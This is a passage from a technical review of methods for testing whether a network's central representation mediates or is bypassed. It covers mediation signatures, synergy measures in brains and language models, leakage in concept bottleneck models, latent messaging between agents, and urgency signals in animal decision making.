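Suppose the two-node example keeps its internal link of 0.5 and gains a direct link of strength 9.5 from P to T. A pulse of 1 at P then produces 9.5 at T after one step, through the direct link, and 0.5 after three steps, through S. The direct link carries 95 per cent of the signal, but it belongs to D, so CAB is still 0.5 and all four parts of the signature keep their values. A high score is therefore evidence that a route through S exists, but that route may carry only a small share of the signal.

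An experimenter who has the whole matrix M can calculate what the signature leaves out. The influence of P on T after n steps is the corresponding entry of Mⁿ. If S is clamped at zero, the influence is the corresponding entry of Dⁿ, which is the direct effect. The rest is the mediated effect, since a linear system has no interaction. In the example:

| Steps after the pulse | Total effect on T | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
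|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

This calculation also includes signals that leave S, pass through R and re-enter S, whereas each block of H covers a single pass through S. Reporting the result next to the signature would show whether a mediator is the main route or a minor one.

### A perfect score for a relay

A high score does not show integration either. Suppose R has four modules and S has four nodes with no links between them. Node 1 takes one signal from module 1 and passes it unchanged to all four modules, each of which receives it at a separate node. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 do the same for modules 2, 3 and 4. If all the links have equal strength, the alignment is 1, the number of modes is 4 out of a possible 4, and the breadth is 1. S therefore has the highest possible value on all three parts without combining any signals.

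The modules may well combine the signals they receive with information of their own, which would be integration in the sense used for AFGW. But that would happen inside R, where the signature does not measure it. The dense hub in the benchmark mixes its inputs by adding signals from all four modules into nearly a single sum, and it scores badly because no receiver can separate them again. A group scores well on the signature by keeping many signals distinct and delivering them widely, which is closer to broadcasting than to integration. Showing integration would take a further test, such as the three-answer transplant, on the group the search found.

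### Routes that open only sometimes

A fixed matrix describes most neural networks poorly because their parts respond differently at different levels of activity. For these networks, Kanai replaces M with the network's derivatives along an actual run, which describe its response to very small changes, so the same group can score high at one moment and low at another. In one simulation, a context signal opened the link between receivers and senders. The group had capacity while the link was closed, but hardly any mediation until it opened and alignment rose. Kanai suggests that ignition in the brain could be a sudden rise of this kind.

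Tests that use small changes can miss a route that responds mainly to strong inputs. In another simulation, a route stayed almost closed for weak inputs, carried most at an input strength of about 1.05 and saturated beyond that. Small changes can also miss a route that needs two inputs at once. When Kanai built a route that multiplies two sources, each source alone had an effect of exactly zero, and only a separate measure of their joint effect detected the route. This route behaves like the w × d rule. A group that multiplies its inputs integrates them, but the standard index omits this joint effect and could give such a group a score of zero.

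Estimating the matrix from observation alone takes a lot of data. In a nonlinear network with 58,905 possible groups of four nodes, the planted mediator ranked 36,319th when Kanai estimated the links from 500 observed time steps, and first with 32,000. When the nodes' responses were very steep, the planted mediator no longer ranked first, even when Kanai used the network's exact derivatives, because saturation had changed which nodes mediated.

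The search considers only groups of whole nodes, so it could not find or test a structure made of directions, such as Claude's J-space. Kanai says such candidates are mathematically possible, but warns that they would generally mix S with R and blur what counts as an input or an output.

### Macaques under anaesthesia

Kanai also applied the method to existing recordings from four macaques on 11 experiment days. Each animal had 128 electrode contacts on the surface of the brain and was recorded awake and under deep anaesthesia with ketamine and medetomidine. Kanai paired the contacts to obtain 63 or 64 separate signals per animal and fitted a linear model that predicts each signal 25 milliseconds ahead. Kanai chose each group using all but one of an animal's days and evaluated it on the remaining day, to avoid choosing and testing a group on the same data. The table shows the values under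 anaesthesia divided by those when awake, for groups of three, four and five signals.

| Quantity | 3 signals | 4 signals | 5 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mediation (Q) | 2.47 | 2.13 | 2.35 |
| Capacity | 2.67 | 2.36 | 2.64 |
| Alignment | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Independent modes per signal | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Breadth | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Index | 2.29 | 1.98 | 1.77 |

The index roughly doubled when the animals lost consciousness, so using it as a measure of consciousness would have led to the wrong conclusion. In the three animals with recovery data, total mediation during recovery was only about half its original waking level, so it did not follow the animals' state then either.

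Alignment fell at every group size, which fits the idea that an unconscious brain is worse at passing on what it takes in. The decline was small, though, and less consistent than the rise in strength. In a separate set of 132 comparisons within single days, total mediation rose in 127 and alignment fell in 88. The number of modes fell clearly only in groups of five, and the uncertainty ranges for breadth always included zero change.

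Part of the rise in strength may have little to do with exchange between sites. Anaesthesia produces slow waves, so each signal becomes easier to predict from its own past. The model explained 25 per cent of the variance in new data from awake animals and 89 per cent under anaesthesia. A group with a single node that receives and sends with strength 1 and keeps half its activity from one step to the next has a CAB of 0.5, the same as the two-node group with a link. For the recordings, Kanai counted only routes that spend at least one step inside the group, but a signal that stays at one site meets that condition. The increase remained after several controls, including the removal of all activity below 4 hertz. Kanai has also defined a version of H that requires a move between different sites, but has not yet applied it across several animals.

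Kanai presents this analysis as a demonstration that the quantities can be estimated from real recordings, not as a test of global workspace theory. The relations in the model are predictive and need not be direct causal links. The groups selected on different days often shared few signals, and the sites selected repeatedly were scattered over frontal, parietal and temporal areas, so the study does not locate a workspace in the macaque brain.

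Bypasses are also hard to interpret in recordings. If an experimenter recorded P and T but neither node of S, P's past would still help to predict T, and the fitted model would show a direct link between P and T. Kanai warns that an unrecorded mediator can appear as a connection within R. An apparent bypass may therefore pass through a centre that the experimenter did not record.

### Synergy without a route

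Other methods look for integration in the statistics of a network's activity, without specifying a route. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the underlying idea, partial information decomposition. It divides the information two sources provide about a target into redundant information, which either source provides; unique information, which only one provides; and synergy, which is available only from both together. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is independently up half the time. One switch alone reveals nothing about the lamp, but both together determine whether it is on, so the synergy is 1 bit.

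Most cases are less clear, because there are four unknown quantities and only three equations. The equations fix just the difference between synergy and redundancy:

synergy − redundancy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the sources reduces uncertainty about the target Y. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) gives the example of an AND gate, which is on only when both of its inputs are. Each input alone provides 0.311 bits about the output, and the two together provide 0.811, which is 0.189 bits more than the sum. For this same gate, redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits and synergy anything from 0.189 to 0.5, depending on how redundancy is defined. The popular "minimum mutual information" definition always gives the highest synergy that the equations allow without making another part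 negative.

Under that definition, parts that don't interact can still have synergy. Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, compares two pairs of units. In the first pair, each unit alternates between 0 and 1 regardless of the other. In the second, the units change at random, but whether they match or differ stays the same, so only the pair as a whole is predictable. The measure assigns 1 bit of synergy to each pair. For the alternating units, the pair's past provides 2 bits about its future and the more informative unit alone provides 1, so the measure counts the remaining bit as synergy. Similarly, Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found that a group of randomly moving particles can meet a criterion for emergence even when no particle influences another.

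Neuroscientists have used synergy to look for a workspace in the brain. In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) analysed brain scans of 100 people at rest and identified regions whose relations with other regions were mainly synergistic. They called regions with synergistic relations to many networks "gateways", and those with redundant relations to many networks "broadcasters", because broadcasting gives everyone the same information. A related measure of integrated information between gateways was lower in scans of 15 volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol and 22 patients with severe brain injuries.

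This seems to conflict with the stronger mediation that Kanai found in anaesthetised macaques, but the studies differ in species, drug, type of recording and measure. The measure alone can change the result. When Luppi and colleagues used an older definition of integrated information, the only changes that anaesthesia and brain injury had in common were increases. Their method also has no counterpart to C A^k B, because it identifies gateways and broadcasters from separate sets of statistical relations and does not test whether information that enters at a gateway leaves through a broadcaster.

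Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026). They recorded the overall size of each attention head's output while a model wrote 100-token answers, then calculated synergy and redundancy over time for every pair of heads. Heads in the middle layers were mainly synergistic with other heads, while those in early and late layers were mainly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and in a DeepSeek model when they analysed its expert modules instead of its heads. It was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

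They also disabled heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' output more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced performance on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. When they used reinforcement learning to train only half the heads of a small Qwen model, training the more synergistic half produced the larger improvement. With supervised training, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

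These interventions are good evidence that the models depend heavily on the synergistic heads, but the models could depend on them whether the heads integrate information or only relay it. The synergy scores are weaker evidence of integration than they seem, because high synergy between two heads means that an observer who saw both could predict more than from either one, not that any part of the model reads both. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also reduced each head's output to a single number, which discards its content, and left out the MLP blocks. Riedl and Rosas, who favour using synergy to assess such claims, point out that the result covers only pairs of heads and that no single measure of synergy is best for every purpose.

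Even a perfect measure of synergy would not detect a bypass. Suppose a receiver compares a signal from the centre with one that bypasses it, and responds only if they differ. The synergy is 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if both signals came from the centre or if neither did.

Some of the synergy between heads might be the kind Varley found in the alternating units, where each part is predictable by itself. Varley checked for this in brain data by shifting the signals in time relative to each other, which preserves each signal's own rhythm but breaks the relation between them. The shift raised the measured synergy in many pairs of brain regions. The same check on attention heads would show how much of the synergistic core depends on the relations between heads.

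## Concept bottlenecks and learned messages: side channels, hidden content and ignored channels

In most of the networks discussed so far, training determined what the centre contained, and researchers had to work that out afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers decide in advance what each number in the centre should mean, so experimenters can compare its actual content with the intended meaning.

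*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines such a model as two functions in a row. The concept predictor g turns an input x, such as an X-ray of a knee, into scores for named concepts, such as "bone spurs". The label predictor f turns the scores into an answer, such as the severity of the arthritis:

prediction = f(g(x))

The label predictor receives only the concept scores, so in principle a doctor can read the reasons for a prediction and correct them. If the model has missed a bone spur, the doctor sets the bone spur score to 1, and the label predictor recalculates its prediction. Researchers call this a concept intervention.

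The central layer can fail to do its job in three ways:

- Side channel: information about the label travels past the concepts.
- Hidden content: the concept scores carry information about the label that the concepts themselves do not contain.
- Ignored channel: the later part of the network makes no use of the concepts.

A side channel bypasses the central representation, while hidden content passes through it. Researchers often call hidden content "leakage". Some also use the word for side channels, although detecting the two requires different tests.

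### A score of 0.7 that means "dog"

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates hidden content with pictures of cats and dogs. In a simplified version, the only concept is "fur", and every animal has it. The concept predictor gives cats a score of 0.9 and dogs a score of 0.7. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept prediction is always right. But the label predictor can also be right every time by outputting "cat" when the score is above 0.8 and "dog" otherwise, even though knowing that an animal has fur does not help to tell a cat from a dog.

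Training can reward this code. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

label loss + λ × concept loss

where each loss is −ln of the probability given to the right answer, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. The table compares three pairs of scores, with λ = 1.

| Score for cats | Score for dogs | Concept loss | Label loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.798 |
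| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.231 | about 0 | 0.231 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.111 | about 0 | 0.111 |

With equal scores, the label predictor can only guess, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Giving dogs a score of 0.7 slightly increases the concept loss and almost eliminates the label loss. This code would reduce the total loss for any λ below about 5.5. A larger λ would not solve the problem, because a smaller gap between the scores adds less to the concept loss. The code with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 would reduce the total loss until λ exceeded 120, provided the label predictor could detect so small a difference.

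A concept intervention exposes the code. Suppose someone confirms that a dog in a picture has fur and sets the score for "fur" to 1. The label predictor's output then changes from "dog" to "cat", even though the new score is correct. The concept predictor had already identified the animal and the "fur" score carried the result, so the label predictor is in effect a relay, like the models that He and Wu trained on unreliable memories.

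### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for hidden content by narrowing the bottleneck to a single concept. They used 36,369 knee X-rays, each with a grade for arthritis and ten medical concepts. They compared joint, sequential and independent training. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts. An "oracle" received the true value of the concept instead of a prediction. The table shows the typical error in the predicted grade.

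| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept did nearly as well as one with all ten, and much better than the oracle. The oracle serves the same purpose here as the memory-only bound did for AFGW. The joint models have no side channel, so the extra information that let them beat the oracle must have been in the score.

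The sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues still considered the two similar, since nothing in training pushed the sequential models' concept predictors to learn about the label.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can produce hidden content. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no", and predictions based on the true concepts would be 50 per cent accurate. The label predictor was 69 per cent accurate.

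A score for "is a 4" reflects how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. The label predictor learned to use this variation to tell odd numbers from even ones, although the concept predictor was not trained to encode that distinction. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries also let information through, and the amount increased with the number of concepts.

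A second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that the model needed. The label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the bottleneck had room for only two of them. Accuracy here is the probability that a positive case scores higher than a negative one. From the two true concepts alone, the best possible value can be calculated. The concepts leave the label undecided only when exactly one of them is present, and a comparison is a toss-up only when this is true of both cases, which happens a quarter of the time:

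1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875

A network given the true concepts reached exactly this value, while the jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999. Each of that model's two scores also predicted the missing third concept at about 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried two remedies, and both failed. They added a third, unlabelled number to the bottleneck to hold the missing concept, but that number did not reliably encode it. They also tried making the concept representations uncorrelated, but any concept could still be predicted from any of the representations, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

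Havasi and colleagues then measured the consequences on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. "Soft" models pass on a score for each concept, while "hard" models pass on only a yes or no.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
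| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The figure of 0.1 per cent makes the model look worse than it is, because a photograph counts as a failure if even one concept is wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got about 94 per cent of individual concepts right would have the same score. Even so, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 made the concept predictions much less accurate and left the species predictions almost as accurate as before, so the species predictions cannot have depended on getting the concepts right.

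Supplying the true concepts made the joint and sequential soft models worse, as in the dog example, and made the hard models better. The hard model in the last row of the table predicts each concept using the previous ones, so it can learn, for instance, that fur and scales rarely occur together. It nearly matched the best soft model without using fine differences between scores. Hard concepts don't fully solve the problem, though, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image in some detail.

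### Measuring hidden content

Recent measures compare the information in a concept's score with the information in its true value. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, distinguish hidden content about the label from hidden content about other concepts. For a concept C with the score Ĉ and a label Y, the first kind is

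leakage = I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information. If half of the animals are cats, the score for "fur" provides 1 bit about the label and the true concept provides none, so the leakage is 1 bit. With real scores, these quantities have to be estimated, and Makonnen and colleagues found that the result depends on the classifier used. They tested their measure mainly on artificial data.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, then measures how much better the second predicts the label. The paper also explains that hidden content is easy to miss because it does not lower the model's accuracy.

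Like other probes, these measures test only for presence. A low value can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once:

| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| A vector for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| A probability distribution for each concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
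| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model seems almost free of leakage, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts did not have to carry hidden content. The two designs with richer concepts leaked more than the ordinary one. This fits the criticism in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that a richer representation leaves more room for unintended information.

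### Side channels that designers add on purpose

Designers can rarely list every concept that matters. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave their hard model a deliberate side channel for whatever the named concepts miss. They also defined a completeness score, which is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Here C stands for all the concepts and X for the input. In the example with three concepts and room for two, the two concepts settle the label half the time, so they provide 0.5 bits out of 1, and completeness is 0.5. When Havasi and colleagues left out concepts, the hard model with a side channel matched the accuracy of the soft joint model. Its accuracy fell to that of the plain hard model when they averaged over the side channel. They conclude that the side channel carries the information that would otherwise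 leak. Equal accuracy suggests this but doesn't prove that the information is the same.

Researchers can measure how much a model relies on an open side channel. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) replace the channel's content with values that do not depend on the input. They then measure the share of predictions that stay the same, which they call the Sidechannel Independence Score. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and penalising this reliance during training reduced it. The score is less precise than Debot and Marra suggest. For a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 inputs, they give a range of 58 to 62 per cent, but their formula gives about 56 to 64.

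A model may rely on its side channel even when the concepts contain everything it needs. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. A label predictor that can only add up weighted concepts cannot calculate this, so it needs the side channel to supply the answer. Because the problem is how the predictor combines concepts, extracting more of them from the image would be the wrong remedy.

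*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) randomly switches off the whole side channel during training so that the model learns to work without it. Switching the channel off after training may then make it seem unimportant even if it influences the label when it is on, as with the workspace in He and Wu's two-route models. Replacing one image's side-channel content with another's would test for this.

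*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. If scales are not among the concepts, a model without leakage will struggle to recognise reptiles. On the bird photographs, independently trained models, which limit leakage, lost the most accuracy when concepts were missing. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to also predict well when every concept is set to its true value, so that they can use leaked information and still respond properly to corrections.

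This addresses the complaint that leakage spoils interventions, but it is less convincing as a defence of the model's explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That makes its explanations incomplete, whereas a leaking model's explanations can be wrong. For example, "fur" might be given as the reason for predicting "cat" when it played no part in the prediction.

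### Messages that the listener ignores

The same failures occur when separate agents learn to send each other messages. Lowe and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games in which they could communicate. Sometimes an agent's messages predicted its next action, so the agents appeared to be communicating, but the messages had no effect on the other agent. A message and an action can be correlated just because the same internal state produces both. The modules in He and Wu's single-reader model also ignored their broadcast.

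Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, tried to prevent this through training. One language model writes a plan for a household task in a text-based simulation, and its internal activations go directly to a second model, which carries out the task. A "separation" term in the training objective rewards the second model for responding differently to the right message and to one from another task. An "alignment" term keeps its responses close to those it would give after reading the plan as text. Without alignment, the second model could satisfy the separation term by producing odd words whenever the message changed, without making sensible use of the message.

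The table shows the success rates for a receiver with 7 billion parameters.

| Condition | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Message from another task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Random message with the same mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| No communication | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Trained without the separation term | 58.8% | 60.7% |
| Trained without the alignment term | 56.9% | 54.0% |

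Du and colleagues conclude that without the separation term, the receiver learns to ignore the message and relies on the written task. This is plausible because its success rate falls to roughly that of a model without communication. Even in normal training, the receiver did not distinguish right messages from wrong ones for about the first 2,000 steps, then learned to quite suddenly. But a low success rate is weak evidence that a message has no effect. Removing the alignment term lowered success even more, and a receiver that responded wrongly to its messages would also do badly. To settle the question, one could give the model trained without the separation term a message from another task and check whether its actions stay the same, as they should if it ignores messages.

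On unseen tasks, the random messages worked almost as well as the real ones, so little of the benefit there seems to have come from the messages' content. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) cites two other studies from 2026 in which replacing a channel's message with one irrelevant to the answer preserved much of the channel's benefit. Removing a channel can therefore hurt performance even if the receiver does not use its specific content.

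### Swapping messages that should mean the same

Marincat's own experiment tests what the messages mean. Four copies of a small language model work in a chain. The first reads a starting number, and each of the others can apply one operation described in words. All arithmetic is modulo 17. The copies pass on the result so far in packets of two vectors. Marincat trained ten pairs of these chains. In each pair, the copies in one chain could read only their own parts of the problem, while those in the other could read all of it.

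On new sequences of three operations, the ten restricted chains were right between 58 and 93 per cent of the time. Nine of the unrestricted chains stayed near chance (6 per cent), although they had learned the single operations, and the tenth reached 84 per cent. Cutting the packets reduced this chain and all ten restricted chains to about chance, so ablation did not distinguish the successful unrestricted chain from the restricted ones.

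Transplanting packets between problems tests whether a packet represents only the running value. If one problem starts with 5 and adds 3, and another starts with 2 and multiplies by 4, the running value is 8 in both, so their packets should be interchangeable. In the six restricted chains that Marincat examined, 94 to 100 per cent of answers remained correct after packets with the same value were swapped. Swapping in a packet with a different value usually changed the answer to the one implied by the new value. In the unrestricted exception, answers remained correct after only 12 to 25 per cent of same-value swaps.

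The exception's packets therefore did not work simply as running values. They may have contained other details of the problem, or the receiver may have interpreted them using the text it could read for itself. The swap cannot distinguish between these explanations. The exception is also a single model, and the swaps covered only problems that the chains had answered correctly. The experiment also does not show that the restricted chains did better because information was hidden, since the restriction also identified each copy's part of the problem.

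### What a clamp can and cannot find

Marincat's swap of equal values can detect hidden content that a clamp misses. In the cat and dog example, an experimenter could change the picture from a cat to a dog while clamping the score at 0.9. The answer would stay "cat", so the direct effect would be zero. This would correctly show that no information goes around the centre, but the clamp would hold the hidden content fixed along with the concept.

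The table shows the results of four tests for each failure when it occurs alone. The first two tests change the input, one with the centre free to vary and the other with it clamped. The other two replace the centre's content with content from another input, which should mean something different in one test and the same thing in the other.

| Case | Change input, centre free | Change input, centre clamped | Transplant a different meaning | Transplant the same meaning |
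|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre works as intended | Output changes | No change | Output changes | No change |
| Side channel beside a working centre | Output changes | Output changes | Output changes | No change |
| Hidden content | Output changes | No change | Output changes | Output changes |
| Ignored centre, with a side channel | Output changes | Output changes | No change | No change |
| Ignored centre, no other route | No change | No change | No change | No change |

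A clamp detects side channels but cannot distinguish hidden content from a centre that works as intended. It also detects nothing when the receiver ignores the centre and has no other source, so the experimenter has to check that the input affects the output without the clamp. Only the last column separates hidden content from the other cases. Rounding every score to yes or no would also remove most hidden content but, like zero ablation, may give the label predictor values that were absent from its training.

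The swap requires care when scores reflect real uncertainty. A score of 0.7 may mean that the fur is hard to see, and the label predictor may rightly treat such a picture differently. An experimenter can check whether the score is a calibrated probability by looking at all pictures scored 0.7. If it is, about 70 per cent of the animals should have fur, but in the example all of them do.

An experimenter could run the same test on Claude's J-space with two prompts that imply a spider without naming it, one asking how many legs it has and the other what it spins. The experimenter would swap the prompts' J-space parts in the layers that hold the unspoken concept. If those parts represent only "spider", both answers should stay the same. If Claude answered "eight" to the question about spinning, the J-space part from the other prompt would also contain some of the answer to the question about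 legs.

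## Urgency and control signals that may travel outside the centre

The messages in the tests so far carried content, such as a name, a location or a number. A network may also need urgency signals, which indicate how soon to act, and control signals, which select the module that acts or change how it acts without supplying the content it works on.

There are good reasons for urgency and control signals to have their own route. They can be small. Picking one of four modules takes two bits, while a packet in AFGW, the language model that He and Wu built around a workspace, has 640 numbers. They may also have to arrive early, and a route through a centre adds steps. In AFGW, a packet reaches the other modules only in the round after a module writes it. Finally, an alarm that occupies a small workspace leaves less room for details of the danger.

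On the other hand, an urgency signal is useful to many receivers in the same form. As Nanda argued about Claude, a shared representation best suits information that many circuits read. There are therefore reasons to expect either route, and only experiments can show which one a particular network uses.

### Evidence multiplied by urgency

The idea of a separate urgency signal is best developed in research on how animals decide. Cisek, Puskas and El-Murr (2009), in *Decisions in Changing Conditions*, proposed the urgency-gating model. Let E(t) be an animal's current estimate of how strongly the evidence favours one option, and let u(t) be an urgency signal that grows over time. The animal commits to the option when

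E(t) × u(t) ≥ T

where T is a fixed threshold. Dividing both sides by u(t) gives E(t) ≥ T / u(t), so the animal needs less evidence the longer it has waited. If T is 12 and urgency rises by 1 every second, it needs evidence of 6 after two seconds but only 3 after four.

Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019) explain in *The urge to decide and act* that lowering the standard in this way can increase the reward an animal earns per unit of time. Suppose an animal would choose correctly 75 per cent of the time after one second and 80 per cent after two, and every trial takes three seconds in addition to the decision time. Choosing after one second earns 0.75/4, or about 0.19 rewards per second. Waiting another second lowers this to 0.80/5, or 0.16.

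The main rival to the urgency-gating model is the diffusion model, in which the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. If the evidence stays constant at E, the total after t seconds is E × t. The urgency-gating model multiplies the evidence by an urgency signal u(t), which gives the same result if u(t) = t, so experiments with constant evidence can hardly distinguish the two. Cisek and colleagues therefore changed the evidence during each trial, and people's choices fitted the urgency-gating model better. Carland and colleagues later showed people moving dots and inserted brief pulses of extra motion. A pulse affected the decision only if it fell within a fairly short period, whereas a system that added up all the evidence would have kept the earlier pulses too.

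Much of the other evidence comes from the "tokens task". Fifteen tokens jump, one every 200 milliseconds, from a central circle to either of two targets, and the subject can guess at any time which target will end up with more. After the guess, the remaining tokens jump faster. Ferrucci, Genovesio and Marcos (2021), in *The importance of urgency in decision making based on dynamic information*, object that the tokens are free of noise and always visible, so subjects have little reason to accumulate evidence. This objection applies less to the experiment with moving dots, where the evidence was noisy.

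Researchers also disagree about whether urgency multiplies the evidence or adds to it. *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions* favours addition, because preparation for movement began to build up before any evidence arrived. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* considers both possibilities and a third, in which urgency acts on the circuit that applies the threshold. The difference matters when looking for a bypass, because an urgency signal that adds to the evidence can trigger an action without any, while one that multiplies it has no effect when the evidence is zero.

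### A possible source in the basal ganglia

Urgency seems to affect movements as well as decisions. In blocks of the tokens task that rewarded haste, monkeys chose on less evidence and moved their arms faster. They also moved their eyes somewhat faster, although this made no difference to their reward. Carland and colleagues argue that a signal with such broad effects should come from a region that projects widely. They propose the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that form loops with nearly every other part of it.

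In 2017, Thura and Cisek recorded from the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, while monkeys performed the tokens task. Activity in its outer segment reflected the evidence weakly, and activity in its inner segment, one of the main outputs of the basal ganglia, hardly reflected it at all. But many neurons in both segments became steadily more or less active during each trial, and their activity differed between fast and slow blocks. Neurons in the motor and premotor cortex reflected both the evidence and the urgency.

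*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) compared 637 neurons from five regions in two monkeys. Four patterns accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in their activity. One followed the switch from deciding to acting, and another followed the evidence and then the choice. The other two followed urgency, with one differing between fast and slow blocks and the other rising with time. During deliberation, the pallidum mainly reflected urgency and part of the prefrontal cortex mainly reflected evidence. The motor and premotor cortex reflected both, as one would expect if the two signals travelled separately and met there.

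These recordings show where the signals are present, but not how they got there. Thura and colleagues recorded most of the neurons at different times, and nearly all the prefrontal neurons came from one monkey. They say that establishing cause and effect will require further work, including stimulating one region while recording in another. They also found no separate clusters of neurons for different functions within a region, so an experimenter could not remove urgency where the signals meet just by disabling a particular group of cells.

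These studies also did not test a workspace. The urgency signal from the basal ganglia would bypass the centre if the centre were only the prefrontal cortex, but it would be an input if the centre also included the premotor and motor cortex.

Other experiments challenge the idea that the basal ganglia mainly supply urgency. In *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, mice had to choose between options, and manipulating either of two pathways through the basal ganglia changed which option they chose. *A switchboard with precision*, from the University of Basel, reports on recordings from another output of the basal ganglia in mice reaching for food. Individual neurons paused only during certain movements, such as reaching or grasping, and became more active during others, which is more detail than a signal of urgency alone would need.

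Differences in species, task and part of the basal ganglia may partly explain the disagreement. But even in the monkeys, activity in the inner pallidum began to differ between left and right choices as the premotor cortex approached a commitment, and the two changes were strongly correlated. Thura and colleagues suggest positive feedback between the regions. If they are right, the route that carries urgency also carries some information about the choice by the time the animal commits to it.

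### The dispute over a fast route for threats

The best-known claim of a fast bypass in the brain is about responses to danger. In the 1980s, Joseph LeDoux and colleagues found that rats could still learn to fear a tone after losing their auditory cortex, but not after losing the part of the thalamus that relays sound. LeDoux proposed that a short route runs directly from the thalamus to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. This "low road" would use a crude signal to start a defensive reaction, while a slower route through the cortex supplied the details.

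Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argued in 2010 that this account does not apply well to how people and other primates see threats. They found little evidence that a subcortical visual route to the amygdala works in the proposed way. They also noted that visual signals can spread quickly through the cortex by several parallel routes. They gave the cortex a larger role in evaluating threats and saw the amygdala as one part of a wider network.

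A fast reaction to a threat does not show that the signal bypassed the cortex, because a route through the cortex may also be fast. An anatomical connection alone would not show this either, since an animal may have a connection without relying on it. This argument does not undermine the experiments with rats and tones, which are stronger evidence because they removed one route and tested whether the animals could still learn.

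### A price on information about the goal

In artificial agents, designers can control what each signal is able to reach. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, an early example, limited how much an agent's current goal could influence its actions. They trained the agent to maximise

reward − β × I(A; G | S)

where A is the action, G the goal, S the agent's current state and β the price of information. The information term measures how much knowing the goal helps to predict the action for someone who already knows the state.

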